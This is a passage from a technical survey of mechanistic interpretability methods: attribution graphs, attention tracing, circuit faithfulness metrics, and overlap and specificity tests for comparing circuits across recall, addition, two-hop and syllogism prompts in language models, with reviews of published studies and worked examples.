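Freezing attention patterns matters little when a head only moves information about "36" and "59" to the equals sign, but it can hide the main step in other tasks. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Sally". The graph shows "Sally" features contributing to the answer, but not why the model attended to that name. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes some of their graphs essentially useless.

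A graph for "All K are R. All R are D. Therefore, all K are" could have the same gap. It might show that the answer "D" comes from the D in the prompt, but not how the model used R to select it. A researcher comparing graph sizes could then conclude that the syllogism is the simplest of the four tasks.

In July 2025, Anthropic researchers published an extension that explains attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from how a head calculates its attention score. It combines the vector q at the position that is looking with the vector k at the position it might look at:

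attention score = qᵀWk

The matrix W belongs to the head. If q and k are each a sum of features, the attention score is a sum with one term for every pair of features, one from q and one from k, plus terms for biases and errors. The largest terms show which pairs made the head attend to that position. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

When Kamath and colleagues changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended the prompt with "Aunt Mary", two kinds of feature pair stood out. "Mary" features at the end of the prompt matched "token after Mary" features on "Sue", as in a standard induction head, and "name of an aunt or uncle" features matched each other. In the Sally prompt, preventing the important heads from matching the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" made the model name generic aunts instead of repeating the name.

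The new graphs give the detail about attention that syllogism prompts need, but they lose some detail about calculation. They use sparse autoencoders, which learn features that reconstruct the residual stream, instead of transcoders, which approximate the MLP blocks. Edges through MLP blocks are therefore no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt under study. If a researcher used the new graphs for syllogisms and ordinary attribution graphs for addition, any difference between the circuits might come from the methods.

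A head divides its attention among all the earlier tokens, so explaining the score for "Sally" doesn't fully explain why the head didn't attend to the other words. Heads can also compensate for one another. Kamath and colleagues had to change about 3–10% of heads to get their effects, and suspect that later heads compensated for those that stopped attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

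### Measuring faithfulness

Whichever method produced the circuit, the researcher still has to test its faithfulness. The usual score has a more general form, in which an empty circuit, with every component ablated, takes the place of the corrupted run:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

If the ablation uses activations from the corrupted prompt, the two are the same. In the Texas example, the full model scores 4 and the empty circuit scores −3. A circuit that scores 2.6 has a faithfulness of (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.8.

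With mean ablation, an average over many states should favour neither Austin nor Sacramento, so the empty circuit might score 0. If the circuit still scored 2.6, its faithfulness would be 2.6 / 4 = 0.65. In practice, the circuit's score would probably change too.

The type of ablation also changes what the circuit has to do. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, while mean ablation keeps whatever is common to the prompts being averaged. If the researcher averages over prompts about capitals, the averages already contain the information that the answer is a capital, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Averaging over all four kinds of prompt would remove most of that information, so the circuit would have to include the components that provide it.

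Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrated this on tiny transformers compiled from programs, so their true circuits were known. In one of them, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every input. The circuit needed this connection under zero ablation but not when the ablation used activations from another prompt. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined it with the same kind of ablation that the searches used.

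Miller and colleagues also retested the indirect object identification circuit, the best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised this figure. Replacing activations with those from other prompts instead of with averages lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position. The same circuit scored above 100% under some combinations of these choices and below 0% under others.

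The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores for single prompts also varied widely in the real circuit, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A good average can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves differently from the model.

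Hanna and colleagues expected mean ablation and patching from corrupted prompts to give similar results. Miller and colleagues' tests are evidence against this, at least for the exact scores. Conclusions drawn from comparisons may be more robust. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their main experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation. Wu and Barez's normalised deviation faithfulness avoids the extreme values but still depends on the choice of ablation.

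Comparing the four kinds of prompt requires fixing the type of ablation, token positions and averaging rule in advance and using them for every kind. Miller and colleagues' open library, AutoCircuit, supports zero, mean and corrupted-prompt ablation, so repeating the test with a second type takes little extra work. If the recall circuit is more faithful than the addition circuit under one type of ablation but less faithful under another, the ranking depends more on the choice of ablation than on the circuits.

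### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which components carry the information that separates Texas from California? | Activation patching with the subject swapped | Ignores whatever both prompts share |
| Which of many thousands of neurons or connections matter? | EAP-IG or RelP, then real patching of the top scorers | Estimates may suit some tasks better than others |
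| What partial results does the model use in addition or two-hop recall? | Attribution graph, then interventions on its features | Covers one prompt and has unexplained error nodes |
| How does the model join the premises of a syllogism? | Patching attention heads with the middle term corrupted | Also responds to the loss of a repeated letter |
| Why does a head attend to a particular word? | Attention scores split into pairs of features | Less clear about what MLP blocks compute |
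| Can the circuit pick the right capital once the model knows it needs one? | Faithfulness with mean ablation over capital prompts | Gives the answer type away for free |
| Does the circuit also work out what type of answer to give? | Faithfulness with zero ablation | Can push the model into states it never meets in normal use |

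## Measuring overlap and testing specificity

Once a researcher has a circuit for each kind of prompt, the simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the parts they share. A more demanding test is to ablate each circuit in turn and see which tasks the model gets worse at. The two methods can lead to different conclusions, and ablation is usually the better evidence.

### The Jaccard index

For two circuits A and B, the Jaccard index is

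J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. It ranges from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). Suppose a recall circuit and a two-hop circuit in Gemma 2 2B each contain 23 of the model's 234 components and share 16. Each circuit has seven components that the other lacks, so 30 appear in either and the index is 16/30 ≈ 0.53.

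Two random sets of 23 components would share 23 × 23 / 234 = 2.3 on average, which gives an index of about 0.05. To test whether an overlap is larger than chance, Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution. If the model has N components and the circuits have n and K of them, the probability that they share exactly k is

P(k) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example, random circuits would share seven or more components only about 0.3% of the time. An index of just 0.18 (7/39) would therefore be statistically significant.

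This test treats all components as interchangeable, but Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and only 26 MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 16 random MLP blocks and seven random heads would share about ten components, giving an index of 0.28. With 22 random MLP blocks and one random head each, the index would be about 0.68. A researcher should therefore calculate the chance level using random circuits with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks as the real ones.

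The index is also lower when the circuits differ in size. If a recall circuit of 10 components lies entirely inside a two-hop circuit of 40, the index is only 0.25. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) also reports the intersection over the minimum, which divides by the size of the smaller circuit and would give 1 here. This second measure suits the two questions about capitals, since the computation for the longer question should include the computation for the shorter one.

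Circuits usually overlap much less in their connections than in their components, since two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine simple tasks in GPT-2 Small. Every pair had a component overlap of at least about 0.25, but connection overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15.

### Why overlap is not enough

A high overlap between two tasks' circuits doesn't show that the tasks use the same algorithm. One of Hanna and colleagues' tasks was to name the country after "Tirana, the capital of", and another was to name a category after "diamonds, and other" (gems). The two circuits' components had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Two tasks about choosing a larger number had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each task's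 circuit worked well on the other task.

The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains some of the asymmetry. Which parts the circuits share also matters. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for indirect object identification that contained at least 90% of the components in the known circuit but had a faithfulness of zero. On another task, a circuit failed largely because it lacked a single connection, from the input to the first MLP block.

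Low overlap is also weak evidence that two tasks use separate algorithms. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each preferred the right name on every prompt, even with the rest of the model's connections set to zero.

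When Chen and colleagues ablated either circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. Most of the other circuit was still in place, but it no longer produced the right answer when the remaining connections were also active. So even if a circuit can do the task alone and removing it ruins performance, another circuit may have both properties.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many valid circuits and that none of them is the mechanism. That conclusion may be too strong, because their search optimised thousands of connections for one task and could have found combinations that the intact model doesn't rely on. Still, their result means that a small overlap between a recall circuit and an addition circuit could arise even if the model handled both prompts in the same way.

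### Cross-task faithfulness

Instead of counting shared parts, a researcher can run one task's circuit on another task's prompts. This is cross-task faithfulness, and it uses the usual faithfulness formula with the "wrong" circuit. If F(A, B) is the faithfulness of task B's circuit on task A, then

relative faithfulness = F(A, B) / F(A, A)

A circuit rarely reproduces its own task perfectly, so Kisako and colleagues divide another circuit's faithfulness on that task by the faithfulness of the task's own circuit. For example, if the recall circuit has a faithfulness of 0.8 on recall prompts and the two-hop circuit has 0.6 on the same prompts, the two-hop circuit does 0.6/0.8 = 75% as well as the recall circuit.

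Unlike the Jaccard index, this measure can give different results depending on which circuit is tested on which prompt. The two-hop circuit should work on the recall prompt "The capital of Texas is" if the model finds Austin the same way in both prompts. The recall circuit should fail on the two-hop prompt about Dallas because it lacks the step from Dallas to Texas. If both circuits worked on both prompts, the "two-hop" circuit might be using a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

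The circuits should be about the same size, since a large one is more likely to contain the components needed for another task. The ratio is also unreliable when F(A, A) is low. If the recall circuit's own faithfulness were 0.2 and the two-hop circuit's were 0.15, the ratio would still be 75%, although neither circuit would explain much of the model's behaviour.

### Necessity against a matched control

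Removing any large part of a model does some damage, so a drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence that a circuit matters. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a control, a random set of components from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / normal accuracy

Suppose a model answers 90% of recall prompts correctly, 20% with the recall circuit ablated and 65% with the control ablated. Ablating the circuit lowers accuracy by 70 points and ablating the control lowers it by 25, so the necessity score is (70 − 25) / 90 = 0.5. A score of zero would mean that both ablations lower accuracy by the same amount.

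Some circuits are too large to have a proper control. If a circuit contains 22 of a model's 26 MLP blocks, only four are left for the matching random set. A single random set can also include a vital component by chance, so it is better to draw many.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test whether a circuit is more faithful than, for example, 90% of random ones. They also propose three stricter tests: whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether ablating it removes all of the model's knowledge of the task, and whether all of its connections are needed. They applied the stricter tests to four published circuits from trained transformers. The induction circuit passed two, a circuit for completing code documentation passed one, and the circuits for indirect object identification and for choosing a later year passed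 none. All four were still far from random, so beating a random control is a fairly low bar.

### The specificity gap

A circuit can be necessary for a task because every task needs it. The specificity gap tests for this:

gap for task A = drop on A from ablating A's circuit − mean drop on A from ablating the other circuits

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row is a task, and each column gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating one circuit.

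| Task tested | Recall circuit | Addition circuit | Two-hop circuit | Syllogism circuit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60 | 50 | 58 | 54 | 6 |
| Addition | 20 | 70 | 22 | 24 | 48 |
| Two-hop | 55 | 40 | 60 | 46 | 13 |
| Syllogism | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 | 2 |

For addition, the other three circuits cause a mean drop of (20 + 22 + 24) / 3 = 22 points, so the gap is 70 − 22 = 48 points. This is good evidence that the addition circuit contains something that addition needs and the other circuits mostly lack. It doesn't show that the circuit serves only addition, because ablating it also lowers recall by 50 points and two-hop questions by 40. Addition and recall therefore fall short of a double dissociation, although damage to the recall circuit largely spares addition.

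Recall has a gap of only 6, and ablating any one of the four circuits lowers recall by at least 50 points. Ablating the two-hop circuit should harm recall, since that circuit also has to find a capital, but leaving it out of the mean raises the gap only to 8. Recall seems to depend mostly on components that all four circuits contain.

The two-hop gap of 13 points is weak evidence for a separate step from Dallas to Texas, because most of it comes from the comparison with addition and syllogisms. Removing the two-hop circuit lowers the two-hop score by 60 points, while removing the recall circuit lowers it by 55 and removing the addition circuit lowers it by 40.

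For syllogisms, ablating the two-hop circuit does slightly more damage than ablating the syllogism circuit, so the result doesn't support a mechanism specific to syllogisms. But the test may have been unable to detect one. If the model normally answered only 40% of the syllogisms correctly, all four ablations would have removed most of that accuracy, and the gap between them could not have been large. Ablating smaller circuits might reveal a difference.

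Small gaps can also be noise. With 200 test prompts and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of one accuracy score is about 3.5 points. Using the same prompts for every ablation makes the comparison less noisy, but a 2-point gap would still mean very little.

When two circuits share most of their components, ablating either one removes mostly the same components. Li and Subramani therefore divide each pair of circuits into the components in both, those only in the first and those only in the second, and ablate each set separately. In the Jaccard example, these sets have 16, 7 and 7 components. If ablating the 7 two-hop-only components made the model fail on the Dallas prompt but not the Texas one, that would be much stronger evidence for a separate first hop than the gap of 13.

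### Consistent components, specific neurons

Li and Subramani applied these measures to six tasks:

- two-digit addition, such as "Compute: 47 + 63 ="
- Boolean logic, such as "true and (false or true) ="
- indirect object identification
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt
- ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions
- ARC Challenge, a harder set of the same kind

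The researchers used five models with 2.6–4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they extracted a circuit from the highest-scoring 10% of units. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of these prompt-level circuits. They did this for both components and individual MLP neurons, using two extraction methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

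Component circuits were far more consistent from prompt to prompt than neuron circuits, but the results for specificity were the reverse:

| Average over tasks and models | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
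| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

The EAP-IG component circuits mattered far more than random sets, but for a given task, another task's circuit mattered about as much as its own. The RelP component circuits are harder to interpret because they did little more damage than the controls and may have missed the important components. Their gap was about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the others, so the average describes neither group well.

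In the Gemma models, the component circuits that EAP-IG found for any two tasks had a Jaccard index of at least 0.62. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical, although one task requires evaluating an expression and the other requires picking a name. Neuron circuits for different tasks had an index of at most 0.19, apart from those for the two ARC tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* also found that ablating neurons selected for one kind of task mainly harms performance on that kind of task.

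Neuron circuits may have low consistency partly because of how models do the tasks. Nikankin and colleagues found that models add with many neurons that each cover a certain range or remainder. If a model adds this way, 36+59 and 21+47 should use different neurons, and a circuit built from the neurons common to most sums would leave out much of the calculation.

In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the EAP-IG tests with features from sparse autoencoders and got results similar to those for neurons. With drops measured as a percentage of normal accuracy, the mean gap was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits. They were also somewhat more consistent, mainly because of addition. For that task, the task's circuit made up 41% of each prompt's circuit with features, compared with 4% with neurons.

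Parts of a circuit that recur across prompts aren't always needed for the task. For indirect object identification, 256 features recurred in at least half of the prompts, but ablating them left Gemma's accuracy at 100%. Ablating the features in each prompt's own circuit greatly reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between prompts. Similarly, a circuit for "The capital of ... is" averaged over many states might mostly contain parts that respond to the wording.

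### The exception for addition

Component circuits are partly task-specific. When Li and Subramani ablated only the addition-circuit components that were missing from another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and other tasks lost 25%. An earlier version of the study, which used plain EAP, found a similar contrast in Llama 3.2 3B, with drops of about 83 and 18 points. In that experiment, the difference was much smaller for the ARC and colour questions.

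Addition therefore depends on some components that other tasks largely don't need. Whole-circuit ablation can hide this, because removing another task's circuit also removes components that addition needs. A researcher comparing two whole circuits could conclude that recall and addition use the same mechanism when an important part of addition is separate.

### Disagreement between extraction methods

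The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Someone who extracted a recall circuit with EAP-IG and an addition circuit with RelP would probably find low overlap even if the model used the same components for both.

The two methods agreed more closely on specificity. Under both methods, neuron circuits had much larger gaps than component circuits, so the broad contrast between neurons and components is more trustworthy than any list of the components in a particular circuit.

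The average gaps are harder to apply to individual tasks. Without ablation, four of the five models answered only 57–72% of the Boolean questions correctly. Guessing would get about half right, so no ablation could lower accuracy much. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge count as separate tasks, although their questions are similar and their format is identical. Each task's gap therefore includes the damage from ablating the other's circuit, which makes its own circuit look less specific. Recall and two-hop prompts would cause the same problem.

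The study also didn't include letter syllogisms or prompts like the ones about Texas and Dallas. Its addition results apply most directly to the comparison of the four kinds of prompt, and the results for the other three kinds are still open.

### Reuse as a possible virtue

Li and Subramani suggest that low specificity may be a strength of the model rather than a failure of the extraction method or of the idea of circuits. Training may favour small, reusable mechanisms, such as induction heads, that work on many tasks. A model that can apply the same operation to a new problem doesn't need to learn a separate circuit for it, which may be part of why models generalise. On this view, the shared components are worth studying for their own sake.

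Li and Subramani looked at the three attention heads that appeared in the circuits for all six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B. One, in layer 15, sent most of its attention to the body of the prompt. On addition prompts, it gave 34% of its attention to the digits, and on indirect object identification prompts, it gave 47% to the names. This head may have a similar role in both tasks, finding the relevant tokens, while other components determine how those tokens are processed.

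But another of the three, in layer 4, sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Models often use such heads to hold attention that isn't needed elsewhere. So a component can appear in every circuit either because it performs a useful general operation or merely because the model works badly without it, and a Jaccard index counts both cases the same way.

### Judging a claim that two circuits differ

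1. **Are the units clear?** Circuits can share nearly all their MLP blocks and almost none of their neurons. "Recall and addition use different circuits" is incomplete without the unit.
2. **Did both circuits come from the same method and settings?** In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, changing two settings of EAP-IG on a single task reduced the Jaccard index with the reference circuit to 0.086.
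3. **Is the overlap lower than it is within one task?** In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, circuits for variants of the same task had average overlaps of 0.30–0.66. An overlap of 0.4 between recall and addition would therefore not be unusual for a single task.
4. **Does the chance level allow for the circuits' sizes and their mix of heads and MLP blocks?** A random draw from all components makes almost any overlap look impressive.
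5. **Does each circuit matter more than many matched random sets?** If a circuit fails this test, a difference from another circuit says little about how the model does the task.
6. **Does the difference hold in both directions?** Look for the drop on every task after every ablation, because an average can hide a circuit that harms a related task as much as its own.
7. **Could the test have detected a difference?** The model needs to do each task well enough to have something to lose, and the ablation shouldn't be so large that it ruins everything.
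8. **What happens when only the unshared parts are ablated?** A large shared core can conceal a small specific mechanism, as it did with addition.
9. **Does the result hold on new prompts and new wordings?** A paraphrase alone can change the circuit.

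## What comparisons across prompt kinds have found

No published study appears to have extracted circuits for all four kinds of prompt in the same model. Researchers have compared smaller sets of related tasks, and some of these studies come close to comparing two of the four. Most of the studies include arithmetic, so we know much more about how addition prompts such as "36+59=" differ from other prompts than about how syllogism or two-hop prompts do.

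### Arithmetic, number retrieval and recall

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) compared arithmetic with two other tasks in GPT-J. They ran pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers, such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and the same question with two other numbers. They then patched the output of one MLP block, or of all the attention heads in one layer, from one run into the other. They measured the effect of each patch by how far it moved the probabilities from one answer toward the other.

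The MLP blocks that mattered most at the end of the prompt were around layer 20 of 28. To compare tasks, Stolfo and colleagues calculated what share of the total effect came from MLP blocks in the second half of the model at the last token:

share = Σ log(1 + effect), over late MLP blocks at the last token / Σ log(1 + effect), over all MLP blocks

| Task | What differs between the two prompts | Share |
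|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The numbers and the result | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic | The numbers only (25 + 7 and 14 + 18) | 4.4% |
| Retrieving a number from the prompt | The item asked about | 8.7% |
| Factual recall, such as "Paris is the capital of" | The subject | 4.2% |

The second row suggests that the late blocks carry the result of the sum, since patching them had little effect when both sums had the same result. The prompts in the third row give the number of each of two items Paul has and end with a question about one of them. These answers are also numbers, so having to produce a number can't alone explain the 40.2%. For factual recall, the largest effects were in early MLP blocks at the subject, as in the standard account.

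The arithmetic result held in three other models, with shares of 33.5–43.2%, but Stolfo and colleagues reported the other two tasks only for GPT-J.

They also ranked the 4,096 dimensions of the layer 19 MLP block's output by their effect on each task, then compared the top 400. Sums in numerals and sums in words shared 50% of these dimensions. Arithmetic and number retrieval shared 22–23%. Arithmetic and factual recall shared 9–10%, about the 9.8% expected from two random rankings.

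The last figure may be weaker evidence than it looks that arithmetic and recall use different parts of the block, because late MLP blocks at the last token hardly affect recall. The top 400 dimensions for recall may therefore be mostly noise, and a noisy ranking would match any other ranking at about the chance rate. A fairer test would also compare the tasks in an early layer at the subject, where the effects on recall are largest.

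Stolfo and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of arithmetic with factual recall, and they found a clear difference in where the model computes each. They didn't damage the parts that mattered for one task and measure the harm to the other, so the result isn't a double dissociation.

### Two tasks that select from the prompt

The best-known evidence for shared circuits comes from two tasks that both involve choosing an item from the prompt. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium on indirect object identification and on a task they call Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

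The circuits for names and colours were found by path patching, a form of activation patching that measures one component's effect on a single later component. The search worked backwards from the output and kept the most important 2% of attention heads at each stage. The two circuits shared 25 heads, while four appeared only in the circuit for names and three only in the circuit for colours, giving a Jaccard index of 25/32, or 78%.

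Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide what to copy, and mostly the same heads copy the answer. In the names task, three inhibition heads use the repetition to steer later heads away from the repeated name. In the colours task, three "content gatherer" heads collect information about the object the prompt asks about and direct later heads to its colour.

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. They forced those heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with one more head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

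This intervention is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% figure, because the researchers used what they knew about one circuit to predict how the other would respond. The copying heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as they do to the repeated name in the other task. But the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so the experiment shows that the later part of the circuit can use a correct signal. It doesn't show that the model can produce one.

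The 78% covers only attention heads. Merullo and colleagues let the MLP blocks respond normally throughout, so the two tasks could use those blocks differently without affecting the figure.

The syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium, like the circuit for names, detects a repeated term and suppresses it. Of the main heads that Kim and colleagues identified for syllogisms, 15.14 also has the largest role in copying colours. Head 11.10 suppresses the repeated term in syllogisms, while heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 suppress the repeated name. The model may therefore use a similar procedure with partly different heads, though the two studies used different methods and neither tested the other's prompts.

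### Language tasks and the shared MLP blocks

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, made a much broader comparison, using five models with 2–8 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Five of their tasks were formal, meaning that they tested grammar, word forms or word meanings. One was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The other five were functional, meaning that they used language to do something else:

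- indirect object identification
- a version of Colored Objects
- saying which object is in a given box
- choosing a later year for the end of a war
- naming the capital of a country

For each task, they used EAP-IG on 500 examples to find a circuit, the smallest set of connections that reproduced at least 85% of the model's performance. They then measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index and tested how well each circuit performed the other tasks.

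| Pair of tasks | Median overlap in connections | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

There is hardly any division between formal and functional tasks in how much their circuits overlap. There is some in cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task, although most circuits do poorly on other tasks even within their own group. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits performed them well, all the formal tasks fell into one group. Naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to formed a separate group.

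The three tasks that require choosing an item from the prompt (names, colours and boxes) had an average overlap of 0.27. This supports Merullo and colleagues' finding in larger models, but the overlap is far below their 78%. Differences in models and prompts may explain part of the gap. Measuring overlap in connections rather than heads may also contribute, since circuits usually share fewer connections than heads.

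Every MLP block appeared in every circuit, and most of the connections shared by all the circuits ran between MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues call this the "MLP backbone". It extends through all the layers, so it isn't limited to early processing of the text. When they removed the shared connections from the comparison, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

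In Llama-3 8B, the researchers also found a circuit for short calculations such as "25 + 3 =". It did not overlap especially highly with any other circuit, including the ones for capitals and for choosing a later year. This is the closest published match to a comparison between "36+59=" and "The capital of Texas is". However, the calculations also included subtraction and multiplication, and the researchers compared this circuit with the others only by overlap, so the result is consistent with separate mechanisms but does not establish them.

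### Arithmetic and linguistic circuits

Kisako and colleagues tested whether arithmetic circuits can perform other tasks. Their ten tasks included three-number calculations in numerals and in words, spelling out a calculation without solving it, and three purely linguistic tasks. They used EAP-IG with 500 prompt pairs per task to extract circuits from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three Qwen3 models. The main circuits contained the top 2.5% of connections.

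Sums in numerals and sums in words shared a mechanism in most models. In Llama, the circuit for sums in numerals did 94% as well on sums in words as the circuit for sums in words did.

The hypernym task comes fairly close to factual recall, though none of the linguistic tasks is factual recall itself. The model must complete "Roses, and other" with a category such as "flower", which it has to retrieve from its weights. The table gives each circuit's relative faithfulness on the other task as a percentage, calculated from the raw scores that Kisako and colleagues report.

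| Model | Hypernym circuit on arithmetic | Arithmetic circuit on hypernyms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43% | 18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 2% |

The arithmetic circuits are nearly useless for hypernyms, but the hypernym circuits do a good part of what the arithmetic circuits do, especially in the larger models. This is much closer to a one-way dissociation than to the "largely separate" circuits that Kisako and colleagues describe. They suggest that a few connections may be important for several tasks. If so, low overlap in connections wouldn't mean that the mechanisms are independent.

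The arithmetic circuits were also incomplete. Their faithfulness on their own task was only 0.41–0.61, which inflates the percentages in the first column. Each score is an average of one ratio per prompt, a method that produced extreme values in Miller and colleagues' tests. One linguistic circuit in Llama scored 1.60 on its own task.

Circuit size affected the spelling task most. Spelling out a calculation doesn't require doing it, but the circuit for this task did 71% as well as the arithmetic circuit on arithmetic in Llama, and 80% as well in Qwen3-8B. Kisako and colleagues think that the spelling task needed fewer than the 2.5% of connections its circuit contained, and that the extra ones helped with arithmetic. When they instead used the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness above 0.85, the spelling circuits in Qwen3-8B transferred less well, and the division between arithmetic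 and language became clearer. The division looked much the same with 5% of connections as with 2.5%.

Scoring only the first token of the answer also made some circuits look more alike than they were. In one task, the model had to name the part of an expression to calculate first, such as "2 * 5". Three linguistic circuits in Qwen3-8B did 54–61% as well on this task as the task's own circuit. Their scores fell when the researchers scored the whole expression instead of just the first digit.

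### Why some studies find overlap and others find separation

Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own component circuit usually hurt performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did. Kisako and colleagues studied a different question, which may explain why the separation they report seems to conflict with this result.

Suppose recall uses components A and M, and addition uses B and M. Ablating the recall circuit removes M, which ruins both tasks, so the circuit doesn't look specific to recall. Running the recall circuit alone leaves the model without B, so it can't add. By this test, the two circuits look separate. The MLP blocks that appear in every circuit could be shared components like M.

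The choice of model is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since both studies included Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B and used EAP-IG. The studies' different circuit units explain some of it, because two tasks can use the same MLP blocks through different connections. But when Hanna and colleagues repeated their tests with whole components and with neurons instead of connections, cross-task faithfulness separated the formal and functional tasks more clearly both times, so coarse units don't always hide the difference.

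Circuit size affects overlap more when the units are coarse, because small circuits made almost entirely of MLP blocks have to share most of them. Hanna and colleagues' component circuits were larger, averaging about a quarter of the model, which would be about 58 components in Gemma 2 2B. Even if two such circuits both included all 26 MLP blocks, the remaining 32 heads in each could all differ, and the Jaccard index could be as low as 26/90, or 0.29.

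The studies also used different methods to disable the parts of the model outside the circuit. Li and Subramani replaced their activations with zeros or averages, while Kisako and colleagues used activations from a similar prompt for the same task. The second method keeps whatever the two prompts share, so a circuit can leave out the general parts and looks more task-specific.

The choice of tasks may matter most. Addition was the exception in Li and Subramani's results too, since it depended on some components that other tasks largely didn't need. The studies therefore agree more about arithmetic than their main findings suggest. Arithmetic relies on shared MLP blocks and on some components of its own.

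Similar answers can also create overlap between tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected attention heads using symbolic prompts and found that they also affected results on prompts in ordinary language. Both tasks required a yes or no answer, so the paper cautions that the heads might be involved in both because they help produce the answer, not because they weigh the evidence. The problem is worse for the two prompts about Texas and Dallas, because the answer to both is "Austin".

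### Combining two circuits

If the model answers the Dallas question by finding the state and then its capital, a researcher might expect to build a two-hop circuit by joining the circuits for the two hops. *Circuit Compositions* tested this idea on simpler tasks, using a small transformer with 58 million parameters. The model was trained to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, repeating or reversing a string, or swapping its first and last symbols. The circuits consisted of individual neuron activations.

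Circuits for more complex operations could often perform simpler ones, but not the other way round. The "repeat" circuit copied strings correctly 90% of the time, whereas the "copy" circuit never repeated one correctly. Similarly, a two-hop circuit should be able to perform factual recall, but a recall circuit should not be able to complete two-hop prompts.

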